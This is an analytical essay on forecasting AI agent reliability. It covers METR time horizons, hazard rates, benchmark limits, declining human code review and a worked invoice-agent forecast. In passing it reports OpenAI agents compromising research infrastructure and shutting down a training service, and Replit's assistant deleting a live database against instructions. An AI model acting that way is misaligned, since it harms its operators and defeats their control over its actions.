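The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to fall by more than half in the last column, where the agent has a 48% chance of failing in the first hour and only about a 20% chance of failing in the second if it gets that far. The agent fails most hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on after an hour are mostly easy.

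Zhao proves that any log-logistic or Weibull curve fitted to METR's data is compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, if tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty. More tasks of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not show how the hazard changes within a task.

Comparing two attempts at a task with one attempt at a task twice as long can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the example, an agent succeeds twice in a row on 82% of one-hour easy tasks and 2% of one-hour hard tasks, or 42% overall. This equals its success rate for a single attempt at a two-hour task, as expected when the hazard is constant. The success rate on the longer task would be lower than 42% if the hazard rose during a task, and higher if it fell.

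Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual attempts. For the five leading models in the older data, requiring two successes lowered the success rate as much as making the task 18% to 35% longer. Under a constant hazard, it would have been equivalent to making the task 100% longer. The 95% interval for each model excluded both a constant and a falling hazard. These figures compare attempts made at different times, because attempts launched together might share a cause of failure, such as an equipment fault.

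The newer data are less clear. The same comparison was possible for only five leading models, and the intervals for three of them excluded a constant hazard. When Zhao left out tasks whose human times were estimated by experts rather than measured, none of the ten leading models had an interval that excluded a constant hazard. But no model's interval in either dataset lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that an agent's hazard falls as it works, and gives some support to a rising hazard.

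The test relies on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify:

- Attempts at the same task are independent, apart from how difficult the task is.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- A long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. A four-hour programming task may need a better design from the start than a one-hour task, so an agent could fail the longer task more often without becoming more error-prone as it works. Zhao suggests settling the question by having agents repeatedly attempt the same task cut off at several different points.

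This debate matters for predicting how an agent will do on one particular job, but it does not change the average success rate that a fitted curve gives for a mix of tasks. It also affects how to make an agent more reliable, because dividing a long job into separately checked stages would help more if the hazard rises as mistakes build up than if the agent was going to fail on certain jobs from the start.

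### What repeated attempts show about reliability

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent completes every task half the time, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

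Zhao cites a related finding by Nguyen and Fithian, who grouped together each AI system's attempts at the same task. In 83% of these groups, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An AI system's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and retrying a failed task often produces another failure.

This makes consistent success less demanding than it might seem. Zhao also cites Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length averaged 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so a 12-hour horizon would fall to about five hours. If all tasks of the same length were equally difficult, an agent would need an 84% success rate to have an even chance of four successes (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). With a slope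 of 0.6, the horizon would then be 6.8 times shorter, or less than two hours.

A company with repetitive work may benefit from this pattern. It could identify the jobs that the agent completes consistently and assign it only those. The agent's reliability on them could be far above its average for tasks of that length. But six successes in six attempts show only that reliability is at least 61%, at 95% confidence. Showing at least 99% would take about 300 consecutive successes, on versions of the job that vary as much as the real work does.

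The four-run horizon also differs from the 99% horizon, because an agent there still fails at least one of four attempts half the time. The result shows that success is concentrated in certain tasks, but a forecaster who used the four-run horizon as the 99% horizon would be far too optimistic.

### Measuring 99% directly

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would be the most convincing way to choose between the curves. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has estimated that this would take about 300 diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them containing benchmark errors, such as a scorer that rejects a correct answer.

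The figure of 300 matches the earlier rule for tests without failures. The tasks have to be diverse because repeating a task adds little evidence when the result is usually the same. If an agent always fails one kind of task in 100 but succeeds at the rest, it will get a perfect score on a benchmark that omits that kind.

Ten bands of task length, each covering tasks up to twice as long as those in the band before, would extend from one minute to about 17 hours. At 300 tasks per band, they would require 3,000 tasks, 13 times as many as METR's January suite. Timing people on the longest tasks would be expensive. Four attempts at each of 300 tasks of about 12 hours would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. METR notes that measuring today's 99% horizons would require very short tasks, which are cheaper to time but harder to design and time accurately.

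Label errors could still invalidate the result. An agent that is 99% reliable would fail about three of 300 correctly scored tasks. If the scorers for three more tasks reject correct answers, its measured success rate falls to about 98%, and it appears to fail twice as often as it does. With six such tasks, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so no improvement in AI would produce a 99% horizon on that benchmark. The same errors barely affect a 50% horizon, because the agent already fails about 150 of the 300 tasks at that level.

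## Checking benchmark reliability against real work

Even if a benchmark could measure 99% success accurately, the result would apply only to its own tasks. An agent that pays 99% of test invoices correctly could do much worse in a real finance department, because benchmark tasks are usually easier than real work.

Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can score. A program can check whether code passes a set of tests, but not whether a colleague could maintain it. Forecasts based on such tasks therefore tend to be too early for work that needs judgement. To measure the effect, a company can ask experts to grade a random sample of the outputs that passed. If an agent passes 80% of tasks and the experts would accept three-quarters of those passes, its useful success rate is 60%. Scoring errors can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent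 Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in them, and accuracy rose as a result.

Benchmark instructions usually contain everything an agent needs. At work, a manager may ask for "the usual payments" without mentioning that one supplier is in a dispute. This difference also makes forecasts too early. Rabanser and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by rewording instructions without changing their meaning. Several models did markedly worse on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. A closer test would remove a detail that the agent could find in the company's records or get by asking. The bias is smaller when an agent can question its manager at work, because some benchmarks don't allow questions.

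A benchmark's success rate counts a misnamed folder and a deleted database equally, because mistakes in a benchmark do no real damage. A forecast that uses this rate to predict when agents can work unsupervised will be too early if even a few failures are serious, and too late if nearly all are harmless. A company can check how serious the failures are by running the agent on a copy of its real systems and recording every action that would have caused damage.

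Developers also train models on problems like those in well-known benchmarks, and agents can sometimes look up the answers online. Both can raise scores, which makes forecasts too early for unfamiliar work. Evaluators can correct for this by writing new tasks that people find equally hard and keeping them private. If an agent scores 90% on the public tasks and 75% on the new ones, 75% is the better guide to how it will do in a new workplace.

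### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that a single success rate hides much of what matters in use. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide reliability into four dimensions with 12 metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA's 165 tasks and the remaining 26 in τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. Further runs used reworded instructions, changed data formats or tools that had a 20% chance of failing.

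| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Faults and formats already near the maximum, rewording still uneven |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds | Confidence closer to the success rate, but no better at picking out failures on GAIA |
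| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm could result | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, an average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

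A forecaster cannot convert their score into nines of reliability, because it is not a probability of success. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though it has become more useful. Some of the flat trend on GAIA may come from agents at this halfway stage. The 15 models also include both small, cheap ones and flagships, which makes any trend over time noisier.

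The benchmarks are also too small to show high reliability. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 26 tasks shows only that reliability is at least 89%, and a perfect score on 165 tasks shows that it is at least 98%.

On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence gave no indication of which tasks they had failed. This matters for any office that plans to send doubtful cases to staff. The invoice agent in an earlier example passed 18 of its 20 mistakes to a clerk, but most of these models could not have done the same in customer service by relying on their own confidence.

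### Success on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success changes with task length. Ten open-weight models made 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. With a standard agent design, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

The size of the fall depended very much on the kind of work. A score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, so the time a person takes can be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail. Performance on short tasks was also a poor predictor of performance on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each completed about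 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama completed 54.5% of the longest and Qwen 34.3%.

Most of Khanal and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same risk. They assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Qwen3 32B completed 80.8% of the shortest tasks, so with the same risk at every step it should have completed 0.808⁴, or 43%, of the longer ones. It completed 44.4%. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and the paper uses one of the other two as its example.

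*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) counted steps directly, using synthetic tasks and nine mostly small or older models. In one task, an agent follows a hidden chain in which each link reveals the next. DeepSeek-V3 completed every chain of two or four steps, 67% of eight-step chains and 27% of 16-step chains. Mittal models this decline by assuming each step succeeds with probability *r*, so *H* steps all succeed with probability *r*^*H*.

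Under the formula, an agent that corrects none of its mistakes needs a per-step reliability of 99.99%, or four nines, to complete 99% of 100-step jobs. But Mittal's projections for benchmarks and for production work do not follow from the formula. The paper reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61.

| Number of steps | Success projected in the paper | Success from the formula with *r* = 0.61 | Per-step reliability needed for the paper's figure |
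|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (GAIA) | 42% | 2% | 0.90 |
| 20 (τ-bench) | 33% | 0.005% | 0.95 |
| 100 (production work) | 24% | Effectively zero | 0.99 |

The paper's figures can be right only if agents become more reliable per step as jobs get longer. Averaging separate projections for many models and tasks might produce such figures, because a few nearly perfect model-task pairs would account for most of the average at 100 steps. In that case, no single per-step value describes the agents, and a forecaster should not use the projections.

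Two simple ways of managing an agent's memory did not help with long tasks. Mittal found that shortening the record of earlier steps, which companies do to save money, made success rates fall faster. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for long jobs. None of the ten models did better with it, and six did worse.

### What could replace miles

Software agents have no equivalent of the mile driven, which is easy to count and is the same length for every driver. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the standard engineering definition of reliability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and that nobody has settled these for agents in general. A company can still settle all three for one particular job.

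Finished pieces of work are a better unit of exposure than running time, provided that a company groups them by how long a person would need. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. That figure shows how heavily its researchers use agents, but it would be higher if the agents took longer to do the same work. The definitions below are one possible set.

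| Work | Exposure | Serious failure | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Changes added to the product | An outage, data loss or security hole traced to the change within 90 days | Somebody corrects or redirects the agent before the change goes in |
| Customer service | Conversations closed | A wrong payment, a leak of another customer's data, or false advice that costs the customer money | Staff take over the conversation or reverse a decision |
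| Research | Experiments or analyses finished | A wrong result that colleagues rely on, or damage to shared systems | A researcher corrects the method, repairs the code or restarts the work |

A company needs to record when people step in because their help can hide failures, as it does with safety drivers in self-driving cars. Without the 90-day limit, recent changes would look more reliable than old ones only because their faults had had less time to appear.

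### Operating data from 2026

OpenAI reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If we assume that agents succeeded on half of all such tasks, they succeeded without intervention on fewer than a quarter. Some interventions may only have added information or changed the goal, so agents might have succeeded on some of these tasks without them.

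The success rates come from an AI classifier, and OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 62.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. OpenAI says success generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. The increase could understate progress, since researchers were also giving agents more complex work.

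A task success rate can also miss damage an agent does while working on the task. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training. An agent could take part in a compromise like this and still complete its assigned task.

The most detailed record comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that each engineer merged, or had accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and output per developer had nearly doubled.

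Quality did not visibly decline. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew 1.4-fold per developer while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the total. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

However, a revert records only a mistake that somebody noticed, and people were checking less.

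| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Suppose that 1% of merged changes are bad and staff revert 80% of those, for a revert rate of 0.8%. If bad changes rise to 1.3% but staff notice and revert only 60% of them, the revert rate falls to 0.78% even though bad changes are 30% more common. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and outages, and treat the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

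Other organisations are also reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than on all changes in early 2024. Comments on other changes had fallen by 54%.

Time to merge is an even less certain guide to a change's quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, they found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first review to merge. An agent's record can look good because people give it easy work.

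### Why incident counts cannot give a rate

Outside software, the available evidence is often a single incident. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues use the case to show that the chatbot gave wrong advice without any sign of doubt, but the case does not show how often this happened. Measuring the frequency would require the total number of conversations and the number of customers who received wrong advice and never complained.

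Suppose newspapers report ten cases in a year of an agent deleting a company's database. If agents worked on databases a million times that year, the reported rate is 1 in 100,000. If they worked on them a billion times, it is 1 in 100 million, which is three more nines of reliability. A rise in incidents is just as ambiguous if use is also growing, as Waymo's was in Los Angeles.

Incidents can still show that a safeguard does not work. For example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite written instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have identified this weakness and others before release. That is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards, when they already knew what to look for.

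### Building a reliable system from an unreliable model

A company does not need a reliable model if its checks catch enough of the mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its work wrong and each check misses 20% of ordinary mistakes. If the checks miss mistakes independently, one check cuts the failure rate to 1% and a second cuts it to 0.2%. But if one mistake in ten is of a kind that every check misses, the failure rate stays above 0.5% no matter how many checks the company adds.

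| Number of checks | Failures if the checks are independent | Failures if all checks miss one mistake in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 71 |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 147 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 187 |
| 4 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 197 |

If every check misses the same mistake in 1 of 200 tasks, adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the failure rate below 1 in 200. Shared mistakes are likely when one model writes the code, the tests and the review, because it may misread an ambiguous request the same way each time. People can also share a mistake if they all work from the same wrong specification.

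A company can test whether two checks miss the same mistakes by planting known errors in a sample of work. If each check misses 20% of the errors and the checks are independent, about 4% should get past both. If 15% get past both, the checks mostly miss the same errors and the second adds little. This method covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so it is also worth having experts check a random sample of finished work from scratch.

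Retries are similarly limited when an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, as they were in METR's repeated runs. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 99.2% of the time. An agent that can never do 15% of the tasks and succeeds 94% of the time on the rest also averages 80%, but three attempts raise its success rate only to 85%, even with a perfect test to identify the successes.

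Dividing a long job into short ones can lower the success rate, because every part must succeed. Khanal and colleagues overlook this when they recommend dividing jobs and suggest that success would then approach the rate for a single short task. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of short tasks, so it would complete eight in a row only 55% of the time (0.929⁸), compared with the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks undivided. Dividing the job helps if something checks each part. With a perfect check and one independent retry per part, the same agent would finish all eight 96% of the time.

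Human reviewers are less likely to share a model's blind spots, but their time is limited. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Suppose reviewers used to miss 20% of mistakes and now miss 50% because they are busier. With 3.1 times as many changes and as many mistakes per change as before, nearly eight times as many mistakes would get through. A forecaster who assumes that human review will keep an agent's failures rare should also estimate how many reviewers the company will need.

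### Evidence for faster progress

Low scores can become out of date quickly. By May 2026, METR's January task suite could no longer reliably measure a leading model. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says the explanation he published earlier in the year of why people's AGI timelines were getting longer might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. He cites a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

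AI has also brought practical gains. He and colleagues estimate that it raised output per developer about 1.5-fold under their strictest controls and twofold after nine months of use. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company's computing power had also grown. Both organisations benefited while people were still correcting the agents or reviewing much of their work. AI could therefore be widely used years before it is highly reliable without human help.

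The gains at the software company were also gradual. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, even though the company placed no limit on spending. Forecasters should allow for a delay between a new model's benchmark score and its full effect at work. The delay may be longer in companies with older code, where He and colleagues found no clear gain.

If agents' accuracy keeps rising, their outcome consistency will eventually have to rise too, so extending the slow trend in consistency in a straight line could give much too late a date. An agent with 99.9% accuracy, for example, must score at least 0.996 on outcome consistency, because it has too few failures to be inconsistent on many tasks. Some people argue that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent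 that is always right, but think current agents are too far from that point for the argument to matter. The argument begins to matter before agents are perfect, however, as the 99.9% case shows.

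## Combining the evidence into a dated forecast

Suppose a software company sells an agent that pays 10,000 invoices a month for its customers. In the last two months of 2026, the agent paid 20,000 invoices and made 40 serious errors, which the company defines as wrong payments of more than $1,000. The company asks a forecaster when the agent will reach its target of one serious error in 10,000 invoices. All figures about this agent are invented.

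The agent currently makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 invoices, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 based on forty errors. To meet the target, the rate has to fall twentyfold, so the number of invoices between errors has to double 4.3 times. If each doubling takes four months, as on software benchmarks, the agent would reach the target in 17 months, in mid-2028. If each takes 20 months, as in Tesla's driving data, it would take 86 months, until early 2034. Uncertainty about the current rate moves the 2028 date by about two months in either direction and the 2034 date by about nine.

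The 17-month estimate may be too short because it assumes that failure rates halve every four months, which is theVdoubling time for time horizons. If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the horizon does halve the failure rate on tasks of a given length. On METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, each doubling cuts failures by a factor of 1.8, and the twentyfold fall takes 20 months. On a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the same fall takes 29 months.

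To prove that it has met the target, the agent must process about 30,000 invoices without a serious error, which takes three months with the software left unchanged. But an agent that only just meets the target would have a 5% chance of passing this test. To have an even chance, it must average no more than one serious error in about 43,000 invoices, which requires another 2.1 doublings. The proof would come about 11 months after the agent reaches the target on the fast trend, and nearly four years after on the slow one. On the slow trend, the company would do better to plan a longer test of about 63,000 invoices that allows two serious errors. An agent that averages one serious error in 24,000 invoices would have an even chance of passing that test, so the proof would come about 14 months sooner.

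### Giving each trend a weight

The forecaster must also allow for a plateau, in which the error rate levels off before it reaches the target. The weights here are 30% for the fast trend, 50% for the slow trend and 20% for a plateau. These are judgements, and another careful forecaster could easily choose a weight 15 points higher or lower for any of them.

The fast trend gets substantial weight because a program can check many details of an invoice automatically. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where results can also be checked automatically. It is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, and a company may learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains weeks later. The trend may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early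 2026, predicted that this would probably happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. If the trend returned to its pre-2024 pace of about threefold a year, the invoice agent would need 33 months instead of 17.

The slow trend gets the most weight because it comes from everyday use, although of only one product. Results from real office work would be better evidence, but they can be hard to interpret. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The failure rate on the shorter tasks fell from 77% to 54%. At that pace, failures halve about every 14 months, or every 17 months for the longer tasks. These halving times resemble the slow trend, but the odds of success doubled every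 four to five months, which resembles the fast one.

Both calculations are correct. Halving the failure rate and doubling the odds of success are almost the same when failures are rare, but very different at a 77% failure rate. OpenAI's figures therefore cannot show which trend an agent would follow once it succeeds 99.8% of the time, as the invoice agent does. The invoice agent's own error record will be much more informative.

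The probability of a plateau is the hardest to estimate. METR does not fit its time horizons with a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can imply very different ceilings. The 20% assigned to a plateau here is instead based on what could cause one in this job. Some requests may be so ambiguous that the agent and every check on it misread them in the same way.

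The forecaster needs a spread of dates for each trend to turn the weights into probabilities. In the table, the forecaster assumes an 80% chance that the improvement takes between 0.6 and 1.67 times as long as the central estimate, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For the fast trend, that range is 10 to 29 months. The target counts as demonstrated when the company's agent passes the test with no errors. The agent counts as deployed when half the company's customers stop approving payments, which the forecaster assumes will happen a year after the demonstration.

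| Event | Fast trend, by end of 2028 | Slow trend, by end of 2028 | Combined, by end of 2028 | Fast trend, by end of 2033 | Slow trend, by end of 2033 | Combined, by end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 79% | Under 1% | 24% | Nearly 100% | 47% | 54% |
| Demonstrated | 31% | Under 1% | 9% | Nearly 100% | 12% | 36% |
| Deployed | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 99% | 6% | 33% |

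With a plateau, all of these probabilities are zero. To get the 54%, the forecaster adds 30% of nearly 100% to 50% of 47%.

The deployment row depends most on guesswork. If customers don't wait for proof, as Waymo's passengers did not, the agent could be in wide use before it reaches the target. The 36% chance of proof by 2033 is higher than the 23% chance of success within seven years based on the earlier cases of driving, landing and radiology. The higher figure seems reasonable because those delays are measured from early demonstrations, while this agent already gets 499 invoices in 500 right.

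### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. For the last two rows, suppose that the agent made 400 wrong payments of any size, including the 40 serious errors, and that customers never recovered the money from 10 of those 40.

| Change | Reached by end of 2028 | Reached by end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24% | 54% |
| Current error rate at the lower end of its interval | 26% | 59% |
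| Current error rate at the upper end of its interval | 22% | 49% |
| Fast trend doubles every 196 days instead of every four months | 11% | 54% |
| Slow trend doubles every 14 months instead of every 20 | 24% | 70% |
| 20 points of weight move from the slow trend to the fast one | 40% | 64% |
| 20 points of weight move from the slow trend to a plateau | 24% | 44% |
| Only unrecovered payments count as failures | 32% | 77% |
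| All wrong payments count as failures | 8% | 33% |

Changing the definition of failure affects the forecast for 2033 more than any other change in the table. The definition is also the easiest to settle, since the company only has to write it down. For 2028, the weight and speed of the fast trend matter about as much as the definition, while the slow trend and the plateau hardly matter. Collecting more data on the current error rate would change little.

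The starting point can matter more than the doubling time in a forecast based on benchmarks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months on the fast trend. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

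Real work may be further behind than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on actual research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months even on the fast trend. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the unadjusted gap is larger. The invoice forecast avoids this gap between benchmarks and real work because its starting rate comes from real invoices.

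### Changing the weights as evidence arrives

A year later, the forecaster can count the serious errors in another 20,000 invoices. The expected count is about 5 under the fast trend, about 26 under the slow trend, and about 40 if the agent has not improved. If the count is 12 or fewer, the forecaster multiplies each explanation's weight by the chance of that result under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to 100%.

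| Explanation | Old weight | Chance of 12 or fewer errors | Old weight times chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trend | 30% | 90% | 27% | 79% |
| Slow trend | 50% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Plateau | 20% | 30% | 6% | 18% |

The probabilities in the third column are rough and allow for some uncertainty about the doubling times. After the good result, the probability of the slow trend falls almost to zero, but the probability of a plateau falls by only two percentage points, because an agent can improve quickly at first and then stop improving. Dismissing a plateau because of the good result would therefore be a mistake.

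The forecaster should judge whether there is a plateau by looking at which errors remain. A plateau is more likely if most of the 12 are duplicate invoices that the agent keeps paying after several attempted repairs, and less likely if the errors are all different and none returns after engineers fix it. Two successive counts with no improvement would also make a plateau more likely, provided the agent is still handling the same mix of invoices.

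A long run without errors needs similar care. Suppose the agent pays 5,000 invoices in a row correctly. An agent that still failed once in 500 would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a run, and one that failed once in 2,000 would have an 8% chance. An agent exactly at the target would have a 61% chance, and one ten times better would have a 95% chance. The run is therefore strong evidence that the agent has improved, but weak evidence that it has met the target. Before counting the run, the company should wait long enough for suppliers to complain and check that staff did not keep the difficult invoices for themselves.

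Forecasters sometimes have to update quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits predictions about AI progress in 2026 that its author, who works at METR, made on 14 January. By February, she already thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. She could tell ten months before the year ended because she had predicted quantities that METR measures during the year.

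### Avoiding double counting

Several forecasts can rest on the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many forecasters to revise their dates that November. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues, who belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved their own forecast earlier as a result. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also made what he called a strong update towards shorter timelines.

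If METR's finding is twice as likely when the fast trend is right as when it is wrong, it should raise the invoice forecaster's probability for that trend from 30% to 46%. If she also counts the AI Futures Project's and Davidson's reactions to the finding as two more pieces of equally strong evidence, she will reach 77%. She should update on those reactions only if they contribute new data or a new argument.

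The original finding is also hard for outsiders to assess. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

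Davidson shows how to divide the credit for an acceleration in progress between two possible explanations, that AI was doing more of the research and that each unit of research effort was producing more than before. He argues that anyone who doubts the first explanation should believe the second more strongly, since progress did speed up. A forecaster should not give each explanation full credit for the acceleration.

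The weights for the invoice agent have the same problem. METR's time horizons are the main reason to take the fast trend seriously, so a published forecast built on them is not independent evidence for that trend.

### What other forecasters mean by success

None of the best-known published forecasts gives a date for when an agent will fail only once in 10,000 tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closest. Between 20 April and 11 May, it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Respondents estimated when an AI system would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

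Respondents also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

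The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months, and the same pace would reach eight hours in September 2027. The panel seems to have expected progress to slow, although the medians of two separate questions don't have to describe one path. The eight-hour question may also be hard to settle, because with a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's January tasks could reliably measure.

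Experts have underestimated benchmark progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025, in which experts predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median prediction was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a note below the article, it solved 5 of 15 problems, and earlier models had between them already solved three. With only 15 problems, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 12% to 62%.

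Some forecasts of AI progress have been roughly right or too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares another survey's forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. These mixed results are a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it earlier. Because they concern benchmark scores, they are also weak evidence of whether experts underestimate progress on rare failures.

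A forecaster who uses only the median year from an expert panel leaves out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons more directly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system would qualify if a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this required from three years to one year, and shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time to four months.

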